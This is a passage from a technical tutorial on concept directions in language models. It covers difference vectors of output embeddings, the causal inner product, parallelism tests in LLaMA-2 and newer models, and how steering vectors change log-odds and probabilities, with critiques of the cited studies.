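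Their other test used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". They compared context differences with the difference vectors of the distinguishing words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs (maximum 0.161) and 0.011 for non-matching pairs (maximum 0.081).

A cosine of 0.042 is an angle of 87.6 degrees, so less than 0.2% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The matching average is less than three times the 0.016 typical of two random vectors with 4,096 entries. An average over many pairs could still be reliably above zero, but Jiang and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor a margin of error. The partial alignment in their LLaMA-2 experiments hints that the two sides are related, but it is far below the 1 in the theorem and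 the 0.98 in the simulations, so calling it a strong validation of the theory, as they do, overstates the result.

A small cosine can still have a large effect on predictions. If a context difference has length 100 and a difference vector has length 1, a cosine of 0.042 shifts the log-odds by 4.2 and multiplies the odds by about 67. The schemas are also a hard test because the text hardly fixes the concept in the theorem's sense. Once a sentence has ended in "weak", little in the text favors "weak" over "heavy" as the next word.

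Some individual matches were much closer. The difference between "She is a very charming woman" and "She is a very charming baby" had a cosine of 0.311 with the male–female direction, and the difference between "too wide" and "too narrow" had a cosine of 0.309 with the small–big direction. Both values are far above what random vectors would give by chance, but they are the best matches from a search over all sentence pairs and 27 concepts.

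Jiang and colleagues also found that difference vectors for different concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular, as in their simulations. Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with this many dimensions, so the LLaMA-2 result hardly tests the theory.

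## Measuring how parallel a concept's directions are in a trained model

Theory allows a trained model's difference vectors to be anything from parallel to perpendicular, so the only way to find out how parallel they are is to measure them. This is easy, because it requires only the model's table of output vectors and a list of word pairs. Park and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

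### The procedure

1. Collect counterfactual pairs in which both words are single tokens. Park and colleagues took most of theirs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word pairs, and generated others with ChatGPT.
2. For each pair, subtract one output vector from the other, always in the same order.
3. Set one pair aside and average the difference vectors of the remaining pairs. This average is the estimate of the concept's direction.
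4. Compute the cosine similarity between that direction and the difference vector of the pair set aside. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pair.
5. Compare the same direction with the difference vectors of many random word pairs.
6. Plot all the values for both groups.

Step 3 leaves out the tested pair because any vector is partly aligned with an average that includes it. Even if all n difference vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine of 1/√n with their average. That is 0.5 for the four pronoun pairs and 0.13 for the 63 singular–plural pairs. The average should also exclude every pair that shares a word with the tested one. If a list contains both "ant–black" and "crow–black", their difference vectors can have a cosine of about 0.5 just because both include the vector for "black".

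The number of pairs also affects the result. Suppose any two difference vectors for a concept have a cosine of 0.2. The cosine between a held-out difference vector and the average of the others is then 0.29 with 4 pairs but 0.43 with 63, because averaging more vectors removes more noise. A fair comparison between concepts needs either the same number of pairs for each or cosines between individual difference vectors.

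A mean cosine of 0.3 can come from a list where every pair has a cosine near 0.3, or from one where a third of the pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and the rest have a cosine of 0. The second list probably mixes two concepts or contains many words with other uses.

Random word pairs are a weak control for some concepts. Every pair for the concept thing-to-colour runs from a noun to a colour word, so the difference vectors would be somewhat aligned even if the model did not connect ants with black. A stricter control is to shuffle the partners within the list, so that "ant" goes with "green". Shuffling doesn't change the average difference vector, so any loss of alignment comes from breaking up the true pairs. In the original four-word example, the difference vectors from man to woman and from king to queen both have a cosine of 1 with their average. After shuffling, the vectors from man to queen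 and from king to woman both have a cosine of 0.71 with the same average.

### Why the coordinates matter

The tenfold rescaling of one entry, described earlier, is a special case of a change that leaves all predictions the same. The general version uses any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector b:

g(y) → A g(y) + b, f(x) → (Aᵀ)⁻¹ f(x)

Each token's new score is its old score plus the dot product of the new context vector with b. This dot product is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

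A difference vector Δ becomes AΔ. If Δ = cΔ′, then AΔ = cAΔ′, so parallel vectors stay parallel. But if two difference vectors are not parallel, a suitable A can give them any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. A cosine of 0.4 in one model could be 0.9 or −0.9 in another model that makes identical predictions.

Some of these changes are possible within an ordinary model. LLaMA-2 multiplies each entry of its last-layer vector by a learned weight just before it computes the scores. Training could have made one of these weights ten times larger and the matching entries of the output vectors ten times smaller without changing the scores. The training loss is therefore the same for either set of cosines, although gradient descent may be more likely to produce one than the other.

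### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example. Others have the form ΔᵀMΔ′, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as sex and language can. They choose M so that the directions of any two such concepts are at right angles, and call the result a causal inner product.

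To find one, they assume that a model with d entries per vector has d concepts that are all separable from one another and whose directions span the whole space. Let G be the matrix whose columns are those directions, scaled to length 1 under M. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary, with each token counted once.

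1. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles under M, so GᵀMG = I, the identity matrix.
2. For a direction v, the number (Mv)·g(y) measures how strongly token y expresses that concept, because Mv is perpendicular to all the other directions. Assume that these readings are uncorrelated for separable concepts. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Then GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix, which we can call D⁻¹.
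3. By step 1, MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting this into step 2 gives Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ. Step 1 also gives M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹, so M = Σ⁻¹.

The causal inner product of two difference vectors is therefore ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ′. Using it is equivalent to transforming the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening) and then taking ordinary dot products.

Step 4 sets D to the identity, but Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D. In 4,096 dimensions, M has 8,390,656 free entries and the right angles fix 8,386,560 of them, which leaves 4,096 undetermined. The choice of D does not affect the cosine between exactly parallel vectors or the right angles between those d concepts, but it does affect the other cosines. In the original four-word example, any rule that weights the two entries separately keeps female and royal at right angles. But the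 cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71 if both entries have equal weight, 0.45 if the second has four times the weight of the first, and 0.89 if it has a quarter.

The other assumptions are also strong. Nobody has listed 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and a uniform sample of the vocabulary includes many word fragments. Park and colleagues' check adds no independent support for the assumption. They plotted the readings of all 32,000 tokens and found them uncorrelated for separable concepts, but the covariance of two readings is (Σ⁻¹v)ᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹w) = vᵀΣ⁻¹w, the causal inner product of the two directions, so the check repeats the finding that the directions are at right angles.

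The causal inner product solves the coordinate problem even if these assumptions are false. When the output vectors are multiplied by A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel in ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ′. The table illustrates this with the four words. The rewriting adds the second entry of every output vector to its first, and subtracts the first entry of every context vector from its second. For example, the context vector (−1.099, −1.386) becomes (−1.099, −0.287). All scores stay the same.

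| Steps compared | g(queen) before rewriting | Ordinary cosine | Ordinary cosine after rewriting | Causal cosine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man to woman, man to king | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| man to woman, king to queen | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| man to woman, king to queen | (1, 2) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the covariance matrix before rewriting has rows (0.25, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.6875), and its inverse has rows (4.4, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.6). The causal inner product of the steps (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 4.4 − 0.8 = 3.6. Each step has an inner product of 4.4 with itself, so the cosine is 3.6/4.4, or 0.82.

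Other measures are also unaffected by a change of coordinates. One is the cosine between two columns of a log-odds table, which depends only on predictions. Another is an inner product that weights tokens by their frequency in text, though it would give different values. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* weights each token by its probability in the current context, so the geometry changes from one context to the next. The causal inner product is the special case in which all tokens are equally likely. This happens when the context vector is zero, and hardly any real prompt comes close to that.

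### Results for LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts using 641 word pairs in total, with 100,000 random pairs for comparison. For 26 of the concepts, the difference vectors of held-out pairs were substantially more aligned with the concept's direction under the causal inner product than those of random pairs.

The exception was thing-to-part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This makes sense because the parts of different things need not have anything in common, whereas colour words and capital cities each form a category. It also isn't clear what it would mean to change "bus" into "seats" and leave everything else the same.

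Some of the 27 concepts are not independent tests. The first six are all the possible steps between four verb forms (such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added"), and three of those steps determine the other three. By a later count, only seven of the 27 concepts are about meaning, and the rest concern grammar, word formation or translation. The result is therefore much better evidence about word forms than about the kinds of concept people usually want to monitor.

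Difference vectors can also be more aligned than random pairs and still be far from parallel. Park and colleagues plot projections, which measure how far each difference vector extends along the concept's direction and so depend on the vector's length. After whitening, the projections of random pairs have a standard deviation of √2, and a typical random difference vector has a length of √8,192, or about 91. The scales of the published plots are marked up to 20 or 25. A projection of 20 is 14 standard deviations from zero, so chance cannot explain it. But for a vector of typical length, it corresponds to a cosine of only 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees. The cosine would be higher if difference vectors between related words are shorter than those between random words, which seems likely.

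Jiang and colleagues used the same word pairs in LLaMA-2 and plotted the average cosines within and between concepts, using the ordinary dot product. Difference vectors for different concepts were almost perpendicular. Those for the same concept were partly aligned, but far less than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of natural language, and add that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

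Neither team projected the vectors onto the neutral span, so a low cosine in these tests does not contradict the log-odds theorem. Whitening cannot replace that projection, because it rescales directions without removing any.

The choice of inner product made some difference in LLaMA-2 and a large one in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues were surprised that the directions of most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles even when measured with ordinary cosines. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts, and whitening made these much smaller. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning at all, while cosines under the causal inner product still did. This may be because Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to produce them.

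Translation concepts have a pattern of cosines we might expect. If each language had its own vector, with all the vectors equal in length and at right angles to each other, the step from English to French would have a cosine of −0.5 with the step from French to German, because French is the end of one and the start of the other. It would have a cosine of 0 with the step from German to Spanish, because the two steps share no language. In LLaMA-2, the causal cosines roughly follow this pattern, but the ordinary cosines between English-to-French and the other translation concepts are low whether or not they share a language.

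Right angles between different concepts are weak evidence, since random concepts are also nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random, untrained output vectors show the same geometry after whitening. This criticism does not apply to alignment within a concept, which is less likely to arise by chance in high dimensions.

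### Newer models

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the held-out test on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It used 28 translation concepts, one for every pair of eight European languages, and three others. Simple concepts such as male and female separated cleanly from random pairs, and most translation concepts separated partly. The separation was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish, but still stronger than chance. If each language has roughly one vector, only seven of the 28 translation differences are independent, so this extends the earlier test less than it appears to. It still shows that the basic result is not limited to LLaMA-2.

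*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) ran its own tests on the 27 concepts and eight new ones in the Pythia models, with cross-validation and a null baseline. It also warns that clean pairs are hard to build, since two words often differ in more than the intended concept. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds 23 concepts with 50 pairs each, and matches the words in each pair for frequency, part of speech and word structure. It uses the pairs to evaluate a method for extracting concepts, but they would also suit a better parallelism test because every concept has the same number of pairs.

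In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) cast doubt on whether the causal inner product captures anything specific about concepts. They tried to transfer concept vectors between languages in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a simpler method in 50.3% of cases, while whitening with a matrix that had the same variances along random directions beat it in 51.0%. The right geometry should help with this kind of task, although the experiment doesn't directly test whether output vectors are parallel, because the concept vectors came from activations.

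Acharya and colleagues also found that, in the four models they checked, differences between output vectors lie mainly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot. Whitening shrinks those directions, so ordinary and causal cosines can differ considerably for the same word pairs. It makes sense to report both.

Two other studies show how much a result can depend on the baseline. An extension of the causal inner product to categories predicts that the difference vector from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found this to be nearly true for the output vectors of Gemma 2B, with or without whitening, and argues that word co-occurrence is enough to produce it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested the prediction on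 mathematical concepts, using whitened activations from two R1-Qwen models. The cosine between the difference vector and the parent concept's vector was about −0.67, and replacing the parent with an unrelated concept gave nearly the same value, −0.70. It would be −0.71 for any two concepts whose vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other. The two studies used different kinds of vector, which may explain why their results disagree.

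All these tests use open models, because outsiders cannot read the output vectors of closed ones. They also work only for concepts that single words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, for example, that no particular pairs of tokens correspond to truthfulness.

### What the result is a claim about

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the transformations they treat as harmless. The larger the set of transformations that a statement survives, the stronger the statement. Applied to difference vectors, this gives:

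| Statement | Changes to the output vectors that leave it true |
|---|---|
| The difference vectors are exactly parallel | Any invertible linear change |
| Their average causal cosine is 0.4 | Any invertible linear change, with the covariance recomputed |
| Their average ordinary cosine is 0.4 | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Their average length is 1.5 | Rotations and reflections |

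The choice is not entirely free, because a statement about what a model computes has to hold after any change that the architecture allows and that leaves the outputs the same. LLaMA-2 allows single entries to be rescaled in this way, so its ordinary cosines describe one particular set of parameters. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that people use this particular set, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from it must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The LLaMA-2 tests examined a single trained model.

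Lee and colleagues object to the hypothesis for a different reason. If it means that all concepts have a direction, thing-to-part may already refute it. If it means that only some do, no failure can refute it, because any concept that fails can be counted as one without a direction. They conclude that a testable claim must name one model, one place in the model, one definition of the concept and one dataset. The same label can also refer to different concepts. For Park and colleagues, gender is the difference between words like "king" and "queen", while in a study of Claude 3 Sonnet it was a bias that appeared in sentences about nurses. Evidence that gender has a direction in the first sense is therefore only weak evidence that it has one in the second.

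A careful report of a parallelism test should therefore state:

- the exact model, and whether the vectors come from the output table or from a particular layer;
- the full list of word pairs, and the rule for including them;
- the inner product, including which tokens went into the covariance matrix and how much each counted;
- any projection, with the number of dimensions that remain;
- the distribution of cosines for held-out, shuffled and random pairs.

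With invented numbers, a report of the result might read: "In the output table of LLaMA-2 7B, 11 male–female pairs have held-out causal cosines between 0.08 and 0.45, with a median of 0.30. The median is 0.12 for shuffled pairs, and 95% of random pairs lie between −0.03 and 0.03. We did not project the vectors." This would be good evidence that the pairs share a component, but also that most of each difference vector lies outside that component, since a cosine of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of a vector's squared length.

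## Building a steering vector and predicting its effect

The log-odds theorem is about output vectors, which stay the same while a model runs. Steering changes the other side of the dot product. Someone adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the context vector, and the model scores every token against the sum. For a word pair with difference vector Δ, the softmax identity gives the new log-odds:

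(f(x) + αv)·Δ = f(x)·Δ + α(v·Δ)

The log-odds of the pair therefore shift by α(v·Δ). This shift is linear in the strength α, and it is the same in every text because it does not depend on f(x). Two pairs shift equally only if v has the same dot product with both difference vectors. If the difference vectors are parallel, one pair's shift is a fixed multiple of the other's, whatever v is; otherwise, the ratio of the two shifts depends on v.

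### Two vectors that pass the same test

In the four-entry model, the step from man to woman is (1, 0, 5, 0) and the step from king to queen is (1, 0, 0, 5). A natural way to build a steering vector is to subtract the context vector of a male text from that of a female text. If the texts specify only gender, the result is (0, 0, 6, 6). If they also make clear that the person is a commoner, the context vectors are (−1.099, −6, 3, 0) for the female text and (−1.099, −6, −3, 0) for the male text, and the result is (0, 0, 6, 0). The table shows the effect of adding a third of each vector after "The ruler of a kingdom is a".

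| Vector added | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, woman against man | Log-odds, queen against king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.748 | 0.249 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.93 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | below 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.997 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Both vectors raise the log-odds of "woman" against "man" by 10, so a test on that pair alone could not distinguish them. But (0, 0, 2, 0) does not change the log-odds of "queen" against "king". It also makes "woman" the most likely word, so the continuation becomes female but is no longer royal.

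The log-odds theorem guarantees that any steering vector in the neutral span shifts every word pair equally. Such a vector is a weighted sum of neutral context vectors, each of which has dot product λ with every difference vector, so it shifts every pair by λ times the sum of the weights. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0) raises both pairs by 10. But the steering vectors people build are usually not in the neutral span. The difference between a female and a male text can lie entirely outside it, as (0, 0, 6, 6) does. Whether such a vector works on a new word pair then depends on the part of the difference vectors that the theorem does not constrain.

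### A direction on the context side

Park and colleagues define a second kind of concept direction, which belongs to texts instead of words. Take two texts x₀ and x₁ that satisfy two conditions for a concept W and every concept Z that can vary freely of it:

P(W=1|x₁) / P(W=1|x₀) > 1

P(W, Z|x₁) / P(W, Z|x₀) = P(W|x₁) / P(W|x₀)

The first condition is that x₁ makes the concept more likely than x₀ does. The second is that the probability of Z given W is the same after both texts. For instance, replacing "He" with "She" at the start of a sentence should make female words more likely without changing how likely a female word is to be French. The concept has a context-side direction v if f(x₁) − f(x₀) is a positive multiple of v for all such pairs of texts.

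**Lemma 2.4.** Let u_W and u_Z be the output directions of the concepts W and Z, meaning that every difference vector for a concept is a positive multiple of that concept's output direction. Then v·u_W > 0 and v·u_Z = 0.

The proof applies the softmax identity to the two texts. From x₀ to x₁, the log-odds of a pair that differs only in Z change by (f(x₁) − f(x₀))·Δ. The second condition makes this change zero, so v is perpendicular to u_Z. The first condition makes the corresponding change positive for pairs that differ in W. Conversely, if d − 1 concepts can vary independently of W, and their output directions together with u_W form a basis of the d-dimensional space, then v must be perpendicular to those d − 1 directions. This restricts v to one line, and the first inequality determines its sign.

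**Theorem 2.5.** Adding cv to any context vector leaves the log-odds of every Z pair constant and raises the log-odds of every W pair as c increases.

This result follows directly, because the shift is c(v·Δ). It depends mainly on the assumption that each concept has a single output direction, so the theorem doesn't apply to the four-entry model, where the two steps from male to female are almost at right angles. Where the theorem does apply, pairs with longer difference vectors still shift more.

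The output direction u_W is generally not a good steering vector. In the rewritten version of the four-word example, the output directions are (1, 0) for female and (1, 1) for royal. Adding (1, 0) to a context vector raises the log-odds of royal words as much as those of female words. The lemma requires the steering vector for female to be at right angles to (1, 1), so it must be a positive multiple of (1, −1).

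Texts that meet both conditions are hard to find, so Park and colleagues calculate the steering vector from word pairs. They average the difference vectors to estimate u, scale it to length 1 under the causal inner product, and take v = Σ⁻¹u, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. In the rewritten example, u is (0.5, 0) after scaling and v is (2, −2), which has the right direction. In a real model, the accuracy of v depends on how well the assumptions behind the causal inner product hold.

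With this construction, each unit of steering strength shifts a pair's log-odds by uᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. Park and colleagues plotted this same projection to test whether difference vectors are parallel, so their plots also show the predicted effect of steering at the last layer. At a strength of 0.4, a held-out pair with a projection of 20 gains 8 in log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 3,000. Projections for random pairs have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the same steering typically moves their log-odds up or down by about 0.6.

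### From "king" to "queen"

To test the theorem in LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write texts whose next word should be "king", and kept fifteen for which the model also predicted "king". They then added steering vectors to the context vectors at strengths up to 0.4. The male–female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" about the same. Linearity is guaranteed at the last layer, so the experiment tests whether the dot products are large for the intended concept and close to zero for others.

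The log-odds between the two words in a pair do not determine which word in the whole vocabulary is most likely. The table shows the most likely token after each of three prompts as the male–female vector gets stronger.

| Prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
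| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

Steering works most cleanly on the first prompt. By a strength of 0.3, "king" has dropped out of the top five, which are "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The result still departs slightly from the theorem, under which the log-odds between "queen" and "Queen" should stay constant because the two differ only in capitalisation. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strengths of 0 and 0.1 and below it from 0.2 onwards.

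The results for the other prompts are harder to interpret. The token "em" is the start of "emperor". Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the female concept, but it was already the fourth most likely token before steering, and the pronoun would be ungrammatical there. The token is probably the start of "hereditary", and the vector raised it because it is also a female pronoun. In that prompt "queen" never ranks above second. The vector makes the text female but also moves it away from royalty, as (0, 0, 2, 0) does more strongly in the four-entry model.

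### From log-odds to probabilities

Even a uniform shift in log-odds can have unwanted effects on probabilities. Suppose a model gives "father" 90%, "friend" 9% and "mother" 1% after "He is my", and the steering vector's dot products with these words' output vectors are −1, 0 and 1.

| Strength | father | friend | mother | Log-odds, mother against father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −4.5 |
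| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.5 |

The log-odds of "mother" against "father" rise by exactly 2 per unit of strength. The vector never changes the score of "friend", yet the probability of "friend" more than triples and then falls sharply. It rises because the vector lowers the score of "father" while the score of "mother" is still low.

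There is a general rule behind this. As the strength increases, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at the rate

v·g(y) − (average of v·g over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

The average dot product rises with steering strength, because probability moves towards tokens with higher dot products. A typical token gains probability until the average exceeds its dot product, then loses it. Only the tokens with the highest dot product keep gaining probability, and at very large strengths they have nearly all of it.

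In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a version of this rule for steering vectors made by subtracting average context vectors. They use a simplified, perfectly trained model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. As steering strength increases, tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability before tokens inside it do. There can therefore be a useful range of strengths where unwanted tokens are already becoming less likely while wanted ones are still becoming more likely. The peaks depend on the context, so no single strength is best for all prompts. Tests on eleven language models supported their predictions.

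In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues point out that their earlier tests of log-odds could not detect probability shifting to unrelated words. They propose "dual steering" as a remedy. This method considers all context vectors that give a linear probe the desired reading and picks the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions.

They show that this amounts to adding the probe's weights to the probability-weighted average of the output vectors instead of to the context vector. In practice, the method takes many small steps, each of which solves a system of linear equations with the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. If nearly all the probability is on "father" or "uncle", this matrix contains no variation between male and female, and the equations have no solution. The method then adds a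 small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which pushes the model towards less certain predictions until the variation between male and female reappears.

Dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary addition in Gemma-3-4B. But for several concepts, ordinary addition also kept most of the probability within the word pairs when the added vector was a difference between average context vectors. Using such a vector avoids the type mismatch of adding a probe's weights.

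### Three ways to build the vector

The most common method is to run the model on two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and to subtract the average activations. At the last layer, the effect of this vector is easy to predict:

v·Δ = (average log-odds over texts with the concept) − (average log-odds over texts without it)

We can therefore predict a steering vector's effect from the log-odds table in the check on neutral prompts. Suppose we build the vector by subtracting the average context vector of the table's three neutral prompts from the context vector of "She introduced herself as the". Adding it at a strength of 1 would raise the log-odds of woman/man, girl/boy and queen/king by 3.6, those of heroine/hero by 2.1 and those of actress/actor by 1.8. The log-odds of queen/king would rise as much as those of woman/man because the constant offset of queen/king cancels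 in the subtraction.

This method assumes that the two sets of texts differ only in the concept. Any other consistent difference, such as length, topic or social rank, also ends up in the vector.

A theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a reason to expect the method to work when that assumption holds. The context vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c|x)] + b

where c runs through all complete lists of concept values, and A and b are the same for every text. The rows of A add up to zero, because the proof builds them from differences between probability distributions. For a yes-or-no concept, it follows that the difference between two texts that differ only in that concept is a fixed vector multiplied by the change in the concept's log-odds. All such differences are then parallel, and adding the fixed vector shifts the log-odds by a constant amount.

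The approximation assumes that a text and its next token together determine the concepts almost completely. It also assumes that certain tokens used in the proof give almost the same information about the concepts, which is hard to reconcile with words like "king" and "queen". As a test, the paper compares representation differences for 27 concepts with the weights of linear classifiers. Each concept's difference aligned with its own classifier in several model families. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers were fitted to the same word pairs that supplied the differences.

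Calculating the vector from output vectors, as Park and colleagues do for LLaMA-2, avoids having to match texts. This method needs single-token word pairs instead and relies on the covariance matrix to separate the concept from all others. It gives a vector only for the last layer.

The third method is optimisation, which adjusts v by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answers on a set of examples. It assumes nothing about directions, but nothing in the method ensures that the vector works on other examples. In the four-entry model, the gradient of the log-odds of woman against man is the difference vector (1, 0, 5, 0), so gradient descent on this pair alone, starting from zero, would find a multiple of that vector. The multiple that raises the log-odds of woman against man by 10 is (0.38, 0, 1.92, 0), and it raises the log-odds of queen against king by only 0.38. Training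 on both pairs would fix this case, and a more varied set of examples should help in general.

### Steering in the middle layers

People usually steer at a middle layer, where several layers of computation still separate the added vector from the output vectors. For a small strength, the shift in a pair's log-odds is then approximately

α Δ·(J(x)v)

The Jacobian matrix J(x) describes how small changes at the chosen layer alter the final context vector. It depends on the text, so the same steering vector can shift the same word pair by different amounts or in opposite directions in different texts. This can happen even when the difference vectors are parallel, because parallelism only ensures that all pairs respond in proportion within each text.

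At larger strengths, the shift may not be linear, because many models rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. As the strength grows, the rescaled vector approaches the direction of v and retains less information about the original text. Both papers by Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work.

Still, simple behaviour can survive in practice. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. In their account, the two add up in the log-odds:

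log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^k

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. The linear effect of m comes from assuming that a logistic classifier can identify the concept from the activations.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a statement typical of, say, a narcissist. The vectors were differences between average activations. As the steering strength increased, the probability of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve, as expected if the log-odds change linearly. For strengths left out of the fitting, predictions and measurements had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The formula could also predict how many examples the model needed before it switched to the persona at a given strength.

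The high correlation is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because any two S-shaped curves with similar midpoints correlate strongly. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can follow a smooth curve even if individual prompts respond very differently. The pattern held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two about moral nihilism. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

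### Different vectors with the same effect

Different steering vectors can have the same effect. In the four-entry model, (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) are at right angles, but both add 10 to the scores of "woman" and "queen" and nothing to those of "man" and "king", so their effects are identical in every text. This happens because the differences between the four output vectors span only three of the four dimensions. In a real model whose output vector differences span every dimension, no two steering vectors have exactly the same effect on all tokens at the last layer.

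But researchers don't test a steering vector on every token. Each word pair in a test imposes one linear equation on v. Eleven male–female pairs therefore leave at least 4,085 of the 4,096 dimensions in the smallest LLaMA-2 free, and vectors that differ only in those dimensions give the same test results.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a stronger kind of non-uniqueness for the middle layers. If J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the scores, and v₀ is a nonzero vector with Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c. For small strengths, v and v + cv₀ therefore have the same effect on every token. The proof is correct, but it needs a single v₀ that satisfies Jv₀ = 0 in every text, and such a vector may not exist. As evidence that one does, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the activations of 200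 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. However, 200 prompts cannot cover more than 200 dimensions in any model, and steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary can still affect the output.

The main experiment in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* used steering vectors built for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding random vectors at right angles to these steering vectors barely changed the trait scores. A conference abstract of the work reports that the altered vectors were 95–100% as effective as the originals.

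We should expect a result like this even if every direction affects the later layers, because the altered vector still contains all of v and a random addition is nearly at right angles to any direction that matters for the trait. The random vectors did change the output. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, v moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. So the experiment supports the weaker claim that many vectors have the same effect on one trait but different effects on everything else.

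Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the difference between average activations had a cosine similarity of −0.54 with the direction in which activations varied most, yet steering with either gave similar scores. The sign of the second direction is arbitrary, so its opposite would have been equally valid. If both signs give similar scores, the most likely explanation is that steering with it has little effect on sentiment at the strength tested.

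Optimised vectors provide better evidence because they are known to change the model's behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained steering vectors that make Gemma 3 12B treat a meaningless code name as a particular Python function. The training examples showed only inputs and outputs, but with the vector the model could describe the function in words and code. Subtracting the activations for the code name from those for the real function gave a difference vector that also worked well at early layers. Yet the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference vector, and five training runs for the same function, with different random seeds, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

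## Testing whether a steering vector transfers to new contexts

At the last layer, a steering vector automatically transfers to new texts, but it may not transfer to new word pairs. Most people, however, steer in the middle layers and care about whole answers rather than single words. The theory guarantees neither kind of transfer in that case, so anyone who relies on transfer has to test for it.

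*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes an influential early test by Tan and colleagues in 2024. They built vectors for two chat models and applied them to prompts with added instructions, where the effects were consistently smaller. On many inputs, steering did the opposite of what they intended, partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

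### A table of settings

A sound test builds a vector in every setting and applies it in every setting.

1. Choose settings that differ in one respect, such as topic, language or prompt format. Divide each setting's examples into separate sets for building the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and testing.
2. Build one vector per setting, with the same method and at the same layer, and scale all the vectors to the same length.
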